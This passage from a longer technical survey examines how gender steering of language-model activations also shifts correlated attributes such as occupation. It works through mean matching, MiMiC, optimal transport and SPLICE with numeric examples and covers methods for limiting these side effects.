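These autoencoder results do not depend on the direction of steering. A fixed gender probe detected the new gender in at least 99.4% of cases, both for women steered towards male and for men steered towards female. When the autoencoder encoded and decoded an activation without changing the gender input, the probe misclassified gender in fewer than 0.2% of cases, so the conversions came from the gender input, not reconstruction errors.

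The fixed classifier, which was trained on normal activations, misclassifies occupations more often after steering, but the paper reports only total errors, not which occupations the classifier predicts instead. If it mostly mislabeled female nurses as physicians and female paralegals as attorneys, the errors would match the changes in the text-inversion samples. If the errors were spread evenly across occupations, they would look more like general damage from the stretching. A table of the classifier's mistakes before and after steering would distinguish the two cases.

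### What a probe reads and what the model writes

The probe results on Llama 2 and the rewritten biographies are compatible because they measure different things. A new probe tests whether the steered activation still contains information about the original profession, while the counterfactual text shows which profession the model then writes about.

Gender steering can change the occupation a model writes about while leaving the original occupation readable in the activations. Suppose one number in the activation encodes a professor's field, with −1 for marketing and +1 for education, and the model writes about education whenever this number is positive. Gender steering adds 1.5 to it for everyone, which moves marketing professors to 0.5 and education professors to 2.5. A new probe can still separate the two groups perfectly with a threshold of 1.5. But a fixed probe with a threshold of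 0 classifies everyone as being in education, and the model, whose weights are also fixed, writes about education for everyone.

In Llama 2, a real model, a probe could also recover the original gender after steering had changed the model's word preferences. After MiMiC, a new probe identified the original gender with 89.1% accuracy, better than before steering, yet the model preferred words of the other gender in 90.2% of cases. An accuracy of 54.4% on profession therefore does not establish that the model would continue to write about the original profession.

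A fixed classifier is a better guide to the text, but it may rely on different features than the model does. The dataset also has a single label for all professors, so the profession score could be perfect even if every marketing professor became a professor of early childhood education.

The experiments also gave the models different amounts of information about the person. Llama 2 had the whole biography in its prompt, and steering changed only the final layer, after the model had processed that biography. The activation could still carry plenty of information about the person's work, and later tokens could access the unmodified prompt through attention. In the samples from the study of professors, several pairs of texts agree only up to a phrase such as "assistant professor at the Department of", and both the original and the steered model then appear to make up the rest. A change at layer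 16 can have a large effect at that point, because nothing earlier in the text specifies the person's field.

With such short openings, steering changed which field the model invented rather than a field stated in the prompt. Steering may therefore change occupations less often when the model continues detailed biographies than when it writes them from a name and a job title. Neither study tested both kinds of prompt with the same model and map.

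## Why a correlated attribute moves with the target concept

Gender steering can change a person's field of work for at least three reasons. The men and women in the fitting data may do different work, so the fitted map captures that difference as well as gender. The model may also represent gender and occupation with overlapping directions. Finally, once the model has written "she", that word influences the text that follows. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues suggest that the fitting data or the model's biased expectations may explain Kyle Thompson's move to early childhood education, but they did not test which was responsible.

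### The make-up of the two groups

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first encodes gender (0 for a man, 1 for a woman) and the second encodes occupation (0 for a surgeon, 1 for a nurse). As in the earlier example with clusters, 20% of the men and 80% of the women are nurses. The men's mean is then (0, 0.2) and the women's is (1, 0.8), so the mean difference is (1, 0.6).

Ideally, steering would move a male surgeon from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where the female surgeons are. Mean matching moves him to (1, 0.6), which is closer to the female nurses at (1, 1) than to the female surgeons. It also moves male nurses to (1, 1.6), further along the occupation axis than any real nurse.

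Matching covariances doesn't help here because the two groups' covariances already agree. The gender number does not vary within either group, and the occupation number has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in both. MiMiC therefore makes the same shift as mean matching. If half of the women were nurses instead of 80%, the variances would differ, but the benefit would be small. MiMiC would place male surgeons at 0.25 on the occupation axis and male nurses at 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 1.3 under mean matching.

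With more occupations, the same arithmetic gives a general formula. If gender and occupation each add a vector to the activation, then

$$\delta = d + \sum_y \big(p_t(y) - p_s(y)\big)\,v_y ,$$

where $d$ is the vector from "man" to "woman", $v_y$ is the vector for occupation $y$, and $p_s(y)$ and $p_t(y)$ are the shares of men and women in that occupation. The sum is zero if both groups have the same mix of occupations.

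The counts for Bias in Bios show how large this part could be. Among the surgeons and nurses, 13% of the men and 90% of the women are nurses, a wider gap than in the example. But nurses make up only 9.5% of all women's biographies and 0.8% of men's. A map fitted to the whole dataset therefore contains only about 9% of the nursing vector. That could change the prediction when the model gives nursing and another job similar probabilities, but it seems too little to make the model classify a clearly described surgeon as a nurse.

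### What exact alignment requires

Mean matching and MiMiC align the groups only partly, but even a map that aligned them perfectly would have to change some men's occupations. If the steered men's activations have exactly the same distribution as the women's, then anything computed from the activations also has the same distribution in both groups. A probe that classifies 80% of the women as nurses will therefore classify 80% of the steered men as nurses. Only 20% of the men were nurses to begin with, so at least 60 in every 100 men, or three quarters of the 80 surgeons, must change from surgeon to nurse.

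An obvious reply is that optimal transport moves activations as little as possible, so it should preserve most occupations. Singh and colleagues present MiMiC as a minimal change for this kind of reason, and the map is the least-cost one when both groups are Gaussian. In the example, the least-cost plan for 100 men works as follows:

- It sends the 20 nurses to female nurses, at a squared distance of 1 each.
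- It sends 20 surgeons to female surgeons, also at a squared distance of 1.
- It sends the other 60 surgeons to female nurses, at a squared distance of 2.

The average is 1.6. Pairing men and women at random would change the occupation of 68 men instead of 60, so minimising the cost helps a little. But any plan that matches the women's distribution must change the occupation of at least 60 men. Raising the cost of changing occupation, as in the earlier version of this example, would not lower that minimum.

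The next table compares the maps. For the last column, we assume a fixed probe that classifies anyone above 0.5 on the occupation axis as a nurse.

| Map | Male surgeon moves to | Male nurse moves to | Mean squared change | Men classified as nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of gender only | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 20% |
| Mean matching or MiMiC | (1, 0.6) | (1, 1.6) | 1.36 | 100% |
| Exact alignment at least cost | (1, 1) for 75%, (1, 0) for 25% | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 80% |

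After mean matching, the fixed probe classifies every man as a nurse, which is more men than it does after exact alignment. As in the earlier example of the marketing professors, a new probe could still separate the men by their original occupation (here with a threshold of 0.8), but only because the two groups still have different distributions. The same difference lets a nonlinear classifier recover gender.

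Retraining the probe cannot help if the alignment is exact. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier predicts an attribute equally often in two groups, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the attribute's true rates in those groups. To see why, suppose 20% of the men and 80% of the women are nurses, and the classifier labels a share $q$ of each group as nurses. It must be wrong for at least $|q - 0.2|$ of the men and $|0.8 - q|$ of the women, which add up to at least 0.6.

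The theorem holds for any transformation of the data and any classifier. At least one group must have an error rate of 0.3 or more, but the theorem does not otherwise determine how the errors divide between the groups. Steering leaves the women's activations unchanged. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the women, $q$ is 0.8 and it misclassifies at least 60% of the men. Partial alignment reduces the conflict but does not remove it. If the shares classified as nurses still differ by 0.2 between the groups, the error rates must add up to at least 0.4.

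The same problem occurs in domain adaptation, which adapts a classifier trained on labelled data from one source to unlabelled data from another. A common approach is to align the activations from the two sources. *Rethinking Distributional Matching Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives an example in which half of the labelled images show vehicles and half show people, while the unlabelled images are 70% vehicles and 30% people. After perfect alignment, the classifier labels only half of the unlabelled images as vehicles. At least 20% of these images are therefore vehicles labelled as people, so the classifier's accuracy cannot exceed 80%.

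With more than two occupations, the smallest share of men who must change is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|p_s(y) - p_t(y)\big| .$$

In Bias in Bios, occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy. If occupation cannot predict gender more accurately than this, exact alignment would have to change the occupation of an estimated 16% to 32% of the men.

### Professors in different fields

The same formulas apply to the academic fields of the professors whose biographies Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used to fit their map. Arranging the biographies in 15,000 pairs doesn't prevent this, because each pair described two different people. MiMiC also ignores the pairing, since it uses only each group's mean and covariance.

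The domain adaptation paper describes the same difficulty with subclasses. Even if both datasets contain the same share of vehicles, one may contain many more motorcycles. Alignment can then lead the classifier to mistake the extra motorcycles for people. Similarly, two datasets with equal shares of "professor" can have different shares of marketing and education.

The size of the effect depends on how much men and women differ in the fields they work in. Suppose 5% of male professors and 15% of female professors work in education. Mean matching would move each man's activation only a tenth of the way towards education, and exact alignment would have to change the field of at least 10 in 100 men. If differences like this were the only cause, steering would seldom change a field that was already clear from the text.

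The experiment was sensitive to small changes in the scores because the prompts often named no field. For example, if "education" has a probability of 10% and steering raises its score by 1, the probability rises to 23%.

The words whose probability changed most reflect more than one influence. When the model was steered from male to female, "clinical", "psychology", "courses" and "literature" were among the words that gained most, and "biostatistics" was among those that lost most. But "Illinois", "Texas" and "Urbana-Champaign" also gained, while "Michigan" and "Purdue" lost. Illinois has no obvious connection with being a woman. The sampled women may have worked there more often, or a few texts may have repeated the name. Counting these words in the biographies used for fitting would show whether the make-up of the groups explains these changes.

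### Overlapping directions in the model

A map fitted to balanced groups could still change occupation. Suppose that being a woman adds (1, 0.3) to an activation instead of (1, 0), while being a nurse still adds (0, 1). With equal shares of nurses in both groups, the mean difference is (1, 0.3). With the original shares, it is (1, 0.9). In the second coordinate, 0.3 comes from the overlap between the gender and occupation directions, and 0.6 comes from the unequal shares of nurses.

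With balanced groups, a steered male surgeon ends up at (1, 0.3), exactly where the model places real female surgeons. If the later layers then make the word "nurse" more likely, they do the same for every woman the model describes as a surgeon, so the map only reveals a fault already in the model. The 0.6 due to the group make-up comes from the choice of fitting data and moves the steered man beyond the real female surgeons.

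The gender vector affects which occupations appear in the text if the weights that later layers use to predict occupation respond to it. For mean matching at the last activation, $E\delta$ shows directly whether "nursing" becomes more likely relative to "surgery". Repeating the calculation with a vector fitted within a single occupation would remove most of the effect of the groups' occupational make-up, leaving the effect of overlap between the representations of gender and occupation.

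No study described here has separated the two parts in this way, but some rewritten biographies are suggestive. Avitan and colleagues fitted MiMiC to biographies from all occupations, where the nursing vector should make up only about 9% of the shift, but one sample still changed a man certified in paediatrics into a nurse practitioner. This could be due to an overlap between "female" and "nurse" in the encoder, the covariance part of the map, or an error by the model that turns vectors back into text.

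In the Florida lawyer example, they also tried erasing gender instead of steering it. The new text still described a general legal practice and named no speciality. Family law appeared only when they moved the vector towards women's biographies. So in this sample, editing the vector and converting it back into text was not enough by itself to add family law. But women lawyers in the dataset may practise family law more often than men, so this example cannot show whether the make-up of the groups or an overlap in the encoder caused the change.

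### What the model predicts after "she"

The remaining cause applies even if the map has no flaws. Suppose steering changed only the pronoun, and the model then continued as usual. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues point out that the original continuation becomes less likely after a female pronoun, because the model has learned which words tend to follow that pronoun.

The counts from Bias in Bios show how strong this effect could be. A model that had learned exactly how often surgeons and nurses in this dataset are men or women, and had to choose between the two occupations, would write "nurse" 13% of the time after "he" and 90% of the time after "she". If we took the cases where it wrote "surgeon" after "he", changed only the pronoun to "she", and reused the same random draws, it would write "nurse" in 88% of them.

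Chatzi and colleagues tested this kind of effect without steering by switching the sex in fictional census records. Each record listed sex near the beginning, followed by attributes such as race, marital status and number of children, then occupation, income and education. The researchers fitted no map, so the make-up of a fitting sample cannot explain the results.

The income changes reported in the section on counterfactual text are the total effect of sex, because the model rewrote everything after that attribute. The researchers also measured the direct effect by keeping every other attribute before income fixed, including occupation. The pattern was the same, but the changes varied less. The researchers describe both effects as moderate.

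The larger variation in the total effect suggests that part of the effect passes through other attributes, but it does not show that occupation is one of them. The model could also have changed the person's marital status or number of children. Some of the variation may come from rewritten text generally tending to diverge. Changing an attribute that should be irrelevant to income would have provided a baseline.

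Chatzi and colleagues report only changes in income for sex, and their results on occupation concern race. When they changed a person's race from Asian American to Black or African American, the occupations written by Ministral 8B shifted from science and technology towards the humanities. They saw a similar pattern with Llama 3. A single demographic word early in a text can therefore change the occupation a model writes later, so "she" could plausibly have the same kind of effect in a biography.

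### Telling the causes apart

Word order in the steered biographies offers some evidence, because a pronoun cannot have caused the field to change if the change came before the model wrote any pronoun. The table lists all nine pairs that Snæbjarnarson and colleagues printed for Llama 3, four chosen as examples and five drawn at random.

| Person | Field before steering | Field after steering | First pronoun after steering | When the field changed |
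|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Marketing, entrepreneurship, management | Early childhood education | She | After the pronoun |
| Webb | Political science | Political science | Her | Unchanged |
| Stanton | Statistical genetics | Educational technology | She | Before the pronoun |
| Benson | Chemistry | Chemistry | She | Unchanged |
| Norton | Developmental psychology | Clinical psychology | She | After the pronoun |
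| Xu | Electrical engineering | Electrical engineering | He | Unchanged |
| Fleischmann | Electrical and biomedical engineering | Electrical and biomedical engineering | He | Unchanged |
| Schneider | Anthropology | Biology | Her | Before the pronoun |
| Holzinger | Electrical and computer engineering | Mathematics and statistics | She | Before the pronoun |

In three of the five texts whose field changed, the new field appeared before the pronoun. For example, the steered model placed Stanton in a school of education before it wrote "she". In the GPT2-XL samples, two men moved out of education although their texts kept male pronouns throughout. The model's reaction to a female pronoun therefore cannot explain all the changes. It could still explain those for Thompson and Norton, but steering also acted directly on the words after their pronouns.

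Some early changes may also be unrelated to gender. The same map changed a moth's location from Sri Lanka to New Guinea, and some changes of department may be equally arbitrary. Moving from anthropology to biology, or from engineering to mathematics, is not obviously a move towards stereotypically female work. Norton's original research was on language development in young children, and the steered text no longer mentions children.

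A better test would separate steering from the pronoun. One could take each original biography and generate four versions with the same random draws:

| Steering | Pronoun | What can change the field |
|---|---|---|
| Off | "He", as in the original | Nothing |
| Off | Changed to "she" | The model's expectations after "she" |
| On | Kept as "he" | Group make-up and overlapping directions |
| On | "She" | All three |

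The comparison of direct and total effects in the census experiment uses the same logic. A shift of the same size in a random direction would show how many changes of field result from disturbing the model in general. Refitting the map to men and women with the same mix of fields would then separate the two remaining causes in the third row, because it would remove the changes that come from the make-up of the groups. Any changes that persist would point to overlapping directions.

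The test would be imperfect because "she" after the name Kyle is unusual, and the model might react to the contradiction as well as to the pronoun. Steering and the pronoun may also reinforce each other, in which case their separate effects would not add up to their combined effect. For example, a small push towards education might have no visible effect after "he" but be enough to change the field after "she". Still, nobody seems to have run this simple comparison on the biographies.

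### Perfect steering scores and growing errors

A standard success rate does not reveal this damage because it measures only whether the target concept changed. Simai and colleagues showed the problem in a simulation where they knew the correct result for every example.

They gave each artificial example three content numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution, and a concept with four possible values. To link the two, they computed a score from the first content number $U_0$ and random noise $\varepsilon$:

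$$s = \alpha U_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\varepsilon .$$

The concept was the score's quartile. With $\alpha = 0$, content and concept were independent, and with $\alpha = 1$, the first content number completely determined the concept. A fixed function then turned the content and the concept into an activation of 16 numbers.

For each of nine values of $\alpha$, the researchers trained a new conditional autoencoder on 6,000 examples. They steered 2,000 other examples to a different concept value and compared each result with the true counterfactual, which has the new concept value and the same content. They also measured how often a fixed probe detected the target concept.

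| Dependence $\alpha$ | Squared error after steering | Squared error without steering | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 1.530 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.020 | 1.531 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.533 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.118 | 1.537 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.206 | 1.544 | 100% |

The error grew almost twentyfold while the measured success stayed perfect. Simai and colleagues emphasise that the decline is gradual and that the error always stays far below its level without steering. That comparison understates the side effects. An unsteered example has exactly the right content, so all of its error comes from having the wrong concept. After steering, the concept is right, and the remaining error presumably comes mostly from the content. The total error can therefore be small even when the one attribute that depends on the concept has changed considerably.

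Their separate test of the autoencoder's code supports this reading. The two content numbers unrelated to the concept remained almost perfectly recoverable from the code at every value of $\alpha$. Only the related number became harder to recover as the dependence grew. A probe never identified the concept from the code better than chance.

The simulation shows that a detector for the target concept can indicate complete success at every level of damage to a correlated attribute. It does not predict how large the side effects are in language models, because it used a nonlinear autoencoder on invented data, and the researchers did not run MiMiC in the simulation. At $\alpha = 1$, the correct answer also combines content and concept values that never occur together in the data, much like asking a model for a male nurse when its training data contained none.

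### What the counterfactual question asks

The simulation has a correct answer because its designers decided the content should stay the same. Whether a changed occupation in a biography is an error depends on what the user wanted to know.

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) steered a model's gender, generated short biographies with replayed random draws, and counted a new profession as a failure of the method. They object that replaying the draws word by word favours the original words regardless of their meaning. In their example, a player in a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In another scene, option 2 means confronting a lion. Replaying the draws makes option 2 more likely again, although a cautious player would choose something else.

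Their alternative works on a summary of the text that the user chooses, such as the person's job:

1. Identify the job in the original text and infer the randomness that led to it, ignoring the exact words.
2. Use that randomness to predict which job the steered model would have chosen.
3. Sample a text from the steered model that fits the predicted job.

In experiments that also covered games and Reddit comments, this method preserved the meaning of the original better than replaying the draws for each word. It also needs only samples from the model, not its internal scores. But the result depends on how coarse the summary's categories are. If one category is "professor", Kyle Thompson's job counts as unchanged.

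The method cannot keep every job the same either. Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over all the inferred randomness, have the same distribution as ordinary texts from the steered model. If the original model writes about surgeons 80% of the time and nurses 20% of the time, and steering reverses these shares, at least 60% of the counterfactuals must have a different job from the original text. Exact alignment has the same minimum for the same reason. Working with jobs instead of words can prevent accidental changes, but it cannot undo a shift in which jobs the steered model writes about.

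Chatzi and colleagues study what follows from the model's own picture of the world, which they warn may disagree with people's understanding of cause and effect. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues ask what the steered model would have written, so a changed field is a correct answer even though they call it a side effect. Avitan and colleagues argue that texts convey gender in subtle ways, so changing names and pronouns may not be enough. They see it as an advantage that editing a vector can change cues that nobody has listed. Family law in a lawyer's biography may be one of these cues. If so, changing it is part of the intended change by their standard but an error by that of Pona and colleagues.

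A map fitted to two groups of biographies does not estimate how a man's life would have gone if he had been born a woman. His occupation might have been different, since gender can affect schooling, hiring and choice of career. But suppose the female surgeons in the data are younger on average because the profession admitted few women in the past. The map would then make a steered surgeon younger as well, although being born a woman would not have changed his age. The difference between the groups also reflects who has a biography on the web.

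The steered text can be wrong even as a description of a typical woman in the data. In the surgeon–nurse example, 20% of the women are surgeons, but a fixed probe classifies none of the men as surgeons after mean matching. Some changes are errors under any of these interpretations, such as when steering changes a man's field but not his gender, or when "she" received "his" degree in the steered sentence about Benson.

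For many practical purposes, the occupation should stay the same. Testing a hiring system for gender bias, for example, requires two biographies that differ in gender but list the same qualifications. If steering replaces a medical degree with a nursing qualification, the system may have good reason to treat the two biographies differently, and the test no longer measures gender bias. For someone studying the model's stereotypes, the same replacement is a finding, provided it comes from the model and not from the biographies used to fit the map.

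## Ways to limit the side effects

To steer without affecting the occupation, a user can change the data that the map is fitted to, the map itself, or the rule for choosing the steered text.

### Balancing the fitting data

If men and women in the fitting data do different work, one remedy is to compare them within each occupation and average the results:

$$\delta_{\text{within}} = \sum_y q(y)\,\big(\mu_{t,y} - \mu_{s,y}\big)$$

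Here $\mu_{s,y}$ and $\mu_{t,y}$ are the mean activations of men and women in occupation $y$, and the weights $q(y)$ add up to 1. In the surgeon–nurse example, the means for male and female surgeons are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the means for male and female nurses are (0, 1) and (1, 1). The difference is (1, 0) in both occupations, so the weighted average is (1, 0) for any choice of weights. The ordinary mean difference is (1, 0.6), because 20% of the men and 80% of the women are nurses.

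Reweighting the biographies has the same effect. If each male nurse counts 2.5 times and each male surgeon 0.625 times, and these weights are swapped for women, nurses make up half of each group and the mean difference is again (1, 0). For MiMiC, the covariances must be computed with the same weights. Even then, MiMiC can change the encoded occupation if the distributions of men's and women's activations have different shapes within an occupation.

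Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. With these weights, 1,000 men determine the mean about as precisely as 640 equally weighted men would. Discarding surgeons until the two occupations are equal would leave only 400 men. In Bias in Bios, weighting all 28 occupations equally would give the 136 female rappers as much influence as the 53,290 female professors. Keeping the weights close to each occupation's share of the whole dataset avoids most of this problem.

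A harder limit is that the method needs a label for every attribute it should protect. Fitting the map only to professors balances occupation but leaves differences in academic field, which Bias in Bios does not label. Balancing several attributes at once also takes a lot of data. With 28 occupations, 50 states and 5 age bands, there are 7,000 combinations, so a sample of 15,000 men and 15,000 women averages only about two men and two women per combination. A linear regression of the activations on gender and the other attributes needs far less data, but it assumes that the attributes' effects add together.

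Balancing removes only the part of the shift that comes from the make-up of the groups. Any overlap between the model's directions for "female" and "nurse" remains, as does the model's response to the word "she".

None of the papers cited here compares ordinary and within-occupation gender maps on generated text. In the closest test, which concerns topics, Xenos and colleagues fitted steering vectors for ten concepts, once with the natural mix of topics and once with about 90% of the examples from a single topic cluster. They scored the steered text from 0 to 2 on a combined measure of concept strength, fluency and relevance to the instruction. With vectors based on means alone, the skew lowered the score from 0.565 to 0.306. The skewed vector pointed mostly towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849. When the researchers used topic labels to remove that component, the score rose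 to 0.583, so in this case removing the unwanted attribute improved the steered text overall.

However, balancing can make steering look weaker. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares vectors fitted to questions with coded answers, using either one coding or an average over six. The averaged vector depended less on the coding in all four models. Under the original coding, its effect was 1.255, compared with 4.624 for the single-coding vector, but it had the larger effect when the model completed the answer directly. Some of the single-coding vector's apparent strength evidently came from the coding. Similarly, a gender detector that partly relies on occupation could give a balanced gender map a lower score.

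*No Training Wheels* (2025) applies the within-group idea to classifiers. It takes the mean difference in activations between examples of the same class that differ in a confounding variable, then removes that direction from the activations. This improved accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy and had little effect on average accuracy. The method removes a direction and does not steer towards a target, so the result is not evidence about fluency.

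### Removing the correlated part of the vector

One can also fit an ordinary vector and remove the unwanted part afterwards, as Xenos and colleagues did with their topic labels. Suppose $g$ contains the weights with which the model reads gender from an activation, and each row of $R$ contains the weights for a protected attribute. The shortest shift $t$ that changes the gender reading as much as $\delta$ does, without changing the protected readings, solves

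$$\min_t \|t\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g^\top t = g^\top\delta, \qquad Rt = 0 .$$

In the surgeon–nurse example, the result is (1, 0). The result is the same if the model represents women at (1, 0.3) relative to men, so this approach removes overlap as well as the effect of unequal groups. But in that case the steered male surgeon no longer ends up at (1, 0.3), where the model places female surgeons, and later layers may handle the resulting activation less well.

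The more the two readings overlap, the further the activation has to move. If the gender reading has weights (0.6, 0.8) and the occupation reading has weights (0, 1), the solution is a shift of (1.8, 0), which is 54% longer than the original $\delta$. Larger shifts tend to reduce fluency, so the user may have to accept weaker steering. The constraint protects only linear readings at the steered layer, and it has no effect on how the model continues after "she".

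Xenos and colleagues propose a way to reduce the topic component of the steering vector without topic labels. Their method keeps only the directions in which the target group's activations spread further from a common centre than the other groups' activations do on average. In the topic experiment, it scored 0.543 despite the skewed data, and the vector's similarity to the topic direction fell to 0.071. On the full version of that benchmark, it beat ordinary mean differences by 75% to 151% across three models, though prompting for the concept still worked better.

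The method seems less suited to binary gender. When there are only two groups, their means lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the centre. At the method's standard weighting, these distances cancel out, and only the difference between the two covariances can identify useful directions. The covariances are equal in the surgeon–nurse example, so the method can't identify a useful direction there. It would need more groups of texts to compare.

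### Preserving covariance with the occupation

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed a method for concept erasure that explicitly protects a second attribute. They call it SPLICE, and later papers call it SPLINCE. For activations $X$ with a mean of zero, a concept $Z$ to erase and an attribute $Y$ to preserve, it looks for the matrix $P$ with the smallest mean squared change that satisfies

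$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY},$$

where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ and $\Sigma_{XY}$ are the covariances of the activations with the two labels. The first condition is the one LEACE uses to hide a concept from linear probes. The second keeps the linear relationship between activations and occupation exactly as it was. The solution is

$$P = W^{+}\,V\,(U^\top V)^{-1}\,U^\top W .$$

As in LEACE, $W$ whitens the activations and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The columns of $U$ span every whitened direction perpendicular to the gender covariance. The columns of $V$ span the whitened occupation covariance and the directions perpendicular to both covariances. The middle part removes the gender covariance and leaves every direction spanned by $V$ unchanged. A solution exists only if the two covariances do not share a direction after whitening.

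With one binary concept and one binary attribute, SPLICE moves each activation along the mean difference $\delta$, as LEACE does. Both methods use a score for gender to set how far each activation moves, but SPLICE's score also has zero covariance with occupation, so SPLICE leaves the average nurse and the average surgeon where they are. The table shows both maps applied to the surgeon–nurse example with equal numbers of men and women.

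| Group | Before | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.31, 0.19) |
| Male nurses | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.3) | (1.25, 1.75) |
| Female surgeons | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.3) | (−0.25, −0.75) |
| Female nurses | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.7) | (0.69, 0.81) |
| Average nurse minus average surgeon | (0.6, 1) | (0, 0.64) | (0.6, 1) |

LEACE shrinks the distance between the occupations along the second axis from 1 to 0.64, while SPLICE keeps it at 1. But SPLICE moves the two rare groups much further, and its mean squared change is 0.53, compared with 0.34 for LEACE. SPLICE also keeps the distance of 0.6 between the occupations along the gender axis, which exists only because most nurses in the data are women. Preserving the covariance with occupation therefore also preserves part of occupation's association with gender.

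Holstege and colleagues first tested SPLICE on Bias in Bios, with "professor or not" as the attribute to preserve. They varied how strongly this attribute correlated with gender in the training data and used test data in which the two were unrelated. The stronger the correlation, the more SPLICE outperformed LEACE in accuracy, overall and for the group with the lowest accuracy. When 90% of the examples were male professors or female non-professors, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the covariance with "professor", while SPLICE kept all of it by design.

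On the full dataset of 28 occupations, SPLICE's advantage over LEACE disappeared. With a fixed classifier, accuracy was 81.1% for both methods, compared with 81.3% before erasure. The gap between men and women was 12.4 percentage points with SPLICE and 12.1 with LEACE. The researchers suggest that gender and occupation are too weakly related in the full dataset for SPLICE's extra condition to matter.

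They also proved that the extra condition makes no difference if one refits a linear classifier without regularisation. Both maps remove the same direction, and the new classifier can compensate for any other difference between them. A language model's later layers cannot adapt in this way, so the choice of map matters more there.

To test this, they erased stereotypes from the last layer of Llama models while preserving factual gender. Each profession in prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" had one score for how stereotypically male it is and another for how male it is by definition ("waiter" as opposed to "waitress"). The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" are multiplied when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no influence. SAL is a simpler eraser that projects out the concept's covariance direction without whitening.

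| Method | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Llama 2 7B: fact | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed the influence of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept the most factual influence. But the model's behaviour still changed even with the covariance preserved. On Llama 2 7B, factual gender became more influential, and its measured influence rose to 78.17 when the researchers applied SPLICE to the last nine layers. In a separate test of which profession a pronoun refers to, accuracy declined as they applied SPLICE to more layers. They report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, where Ravfogel and colleagues steered gender. The SPLICE researchers did not measure fluency.

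### From erasure to steering

Reversing the gender covariance instead of removing it is not enough to turn SPLICE into a steering method. Doubling SPLICE's correction, as LEACE-Switch does with LEACE, would satisfy both covariance conditions. In the example, this would move the average man to the women's mean of (1, 0.8). But male surgeons would land at (0.63, 0.38) and male nurses at (2.5, 2.5), and no man would be near the women in his own occupation.

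The men's activations cannot reach the women's overall mean and also keep the men's mix of occupations, so the target should be the mean that women would have if they had the men's occupations, which is (1, 0.2) here. Computing it requires the same labels as balanced fitting. Gaintseva and colleagues note that SPLICE does not address switching between concepts, and none of the papers cited here tests a steering version of SPLICE.

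MidSteer limits side effects by keeping the overall change small, without naming attributes to protect. The MidSteer paper tests the method on concepts chosen to be unrelated to the target. When toxicity was switched to helpfulness in Llama 2, the average score for sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics was 8.46 out of 10 without steering and 8.48 with MidSteer at strength 5. With the simple reflection at the same strength, it fell to 3.11. This is good evidence that MidSteer avoids general damage, but attributes correlated with the target concept in the data are a harder case.

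Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, replace the strict constraint with a cost. Given an activation $h$ and a steering direction $d$, both of length 1, they choose the new activation $x$ by solving

$$\min_x\ (x-h)^\top \Sigma_w (x-h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d^\top x = \alpha, \quad \|x\| = 1 .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The matrix $\Sigma_w$ sets the penalty for changing activations in each direction, so a user can heavily penalize changes to occupation. The default matrix is based on how ordinary activations vary, which requires no labels but gives occupation no special protection.

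A high penalty on changes in occupation does not help enough if $d$ has an occupation component. Ignoring the condition on length, suppose changes in occupation are penalized ten times as heavily as changes in gender, and the shift must go as far along the direction of (1, 0.6) as mean matching does. The best shift is then (1.31, 0.08). Occupation hardly changes, but gender overshoots by 31% to make up the distance. Using the within-occupation difference as the steering direction would avoid this.

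*STR* (2026) describes a trained alternative that replaces one of the model's components with a new one. The training data specifies both the target behaviour and the behaviours to protect. This could in principle correct nonlinear side effects that an affine constraint misses, but it still protects only the behaviours the user has specified. Ong and colleagues use a steering vector to forecast which other behaviours will change, which could help the user decide what to protect before steering.

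### A steering method tested on occupation

Of the recent steering methods cited here, only the conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues was tested for its effect on a named correlated attribute, occupation, as well as for steering strength and fluency. Raising its strength from 1 to 1.5 made Llama 2 prefer words of the target gender in 94.8% of cases, up from 89.5%. Perplexity rose only from 2.46 to 2.65, and a probe's accuracy on occupation stayed at about 56%, although the probe used activations rather than the finished text.

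The same method did worse when content and concept were more closely linked. In the toxicity experiment, increasing its strength from 1 to 2 raised the share of toxic activations that a fixed probe classified as harmless from 71.3% to 97.1%, but lowered the accuracy of a fixed topic probe from 47.6% to 39.6%, compared with 52.0% without steering. Replacing the activation entirely gave a better balance between the two, with 92.9% classified as harmless and a topic accuracy of 44.8%, but the model could no longer write usable text. A larger autoencoder made the text usable again, though perplexity was still 10.9, compared with 3.44 without steering.

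### Choosing among steered texts

The remaining approach leaves the map as it is and selects texts that keep the original occupation. Pona and colleagues call the results abstract counterfactuals. They treat the occupation $Y$ as the outcome of a random process that includes both writing the text and classifying it. Take the earlier case in which steering lowers the share of texts about surgeons from 80% to 20% and the rest are about nurses, and suppose the original text is about a surgeon. The method then works as follows:

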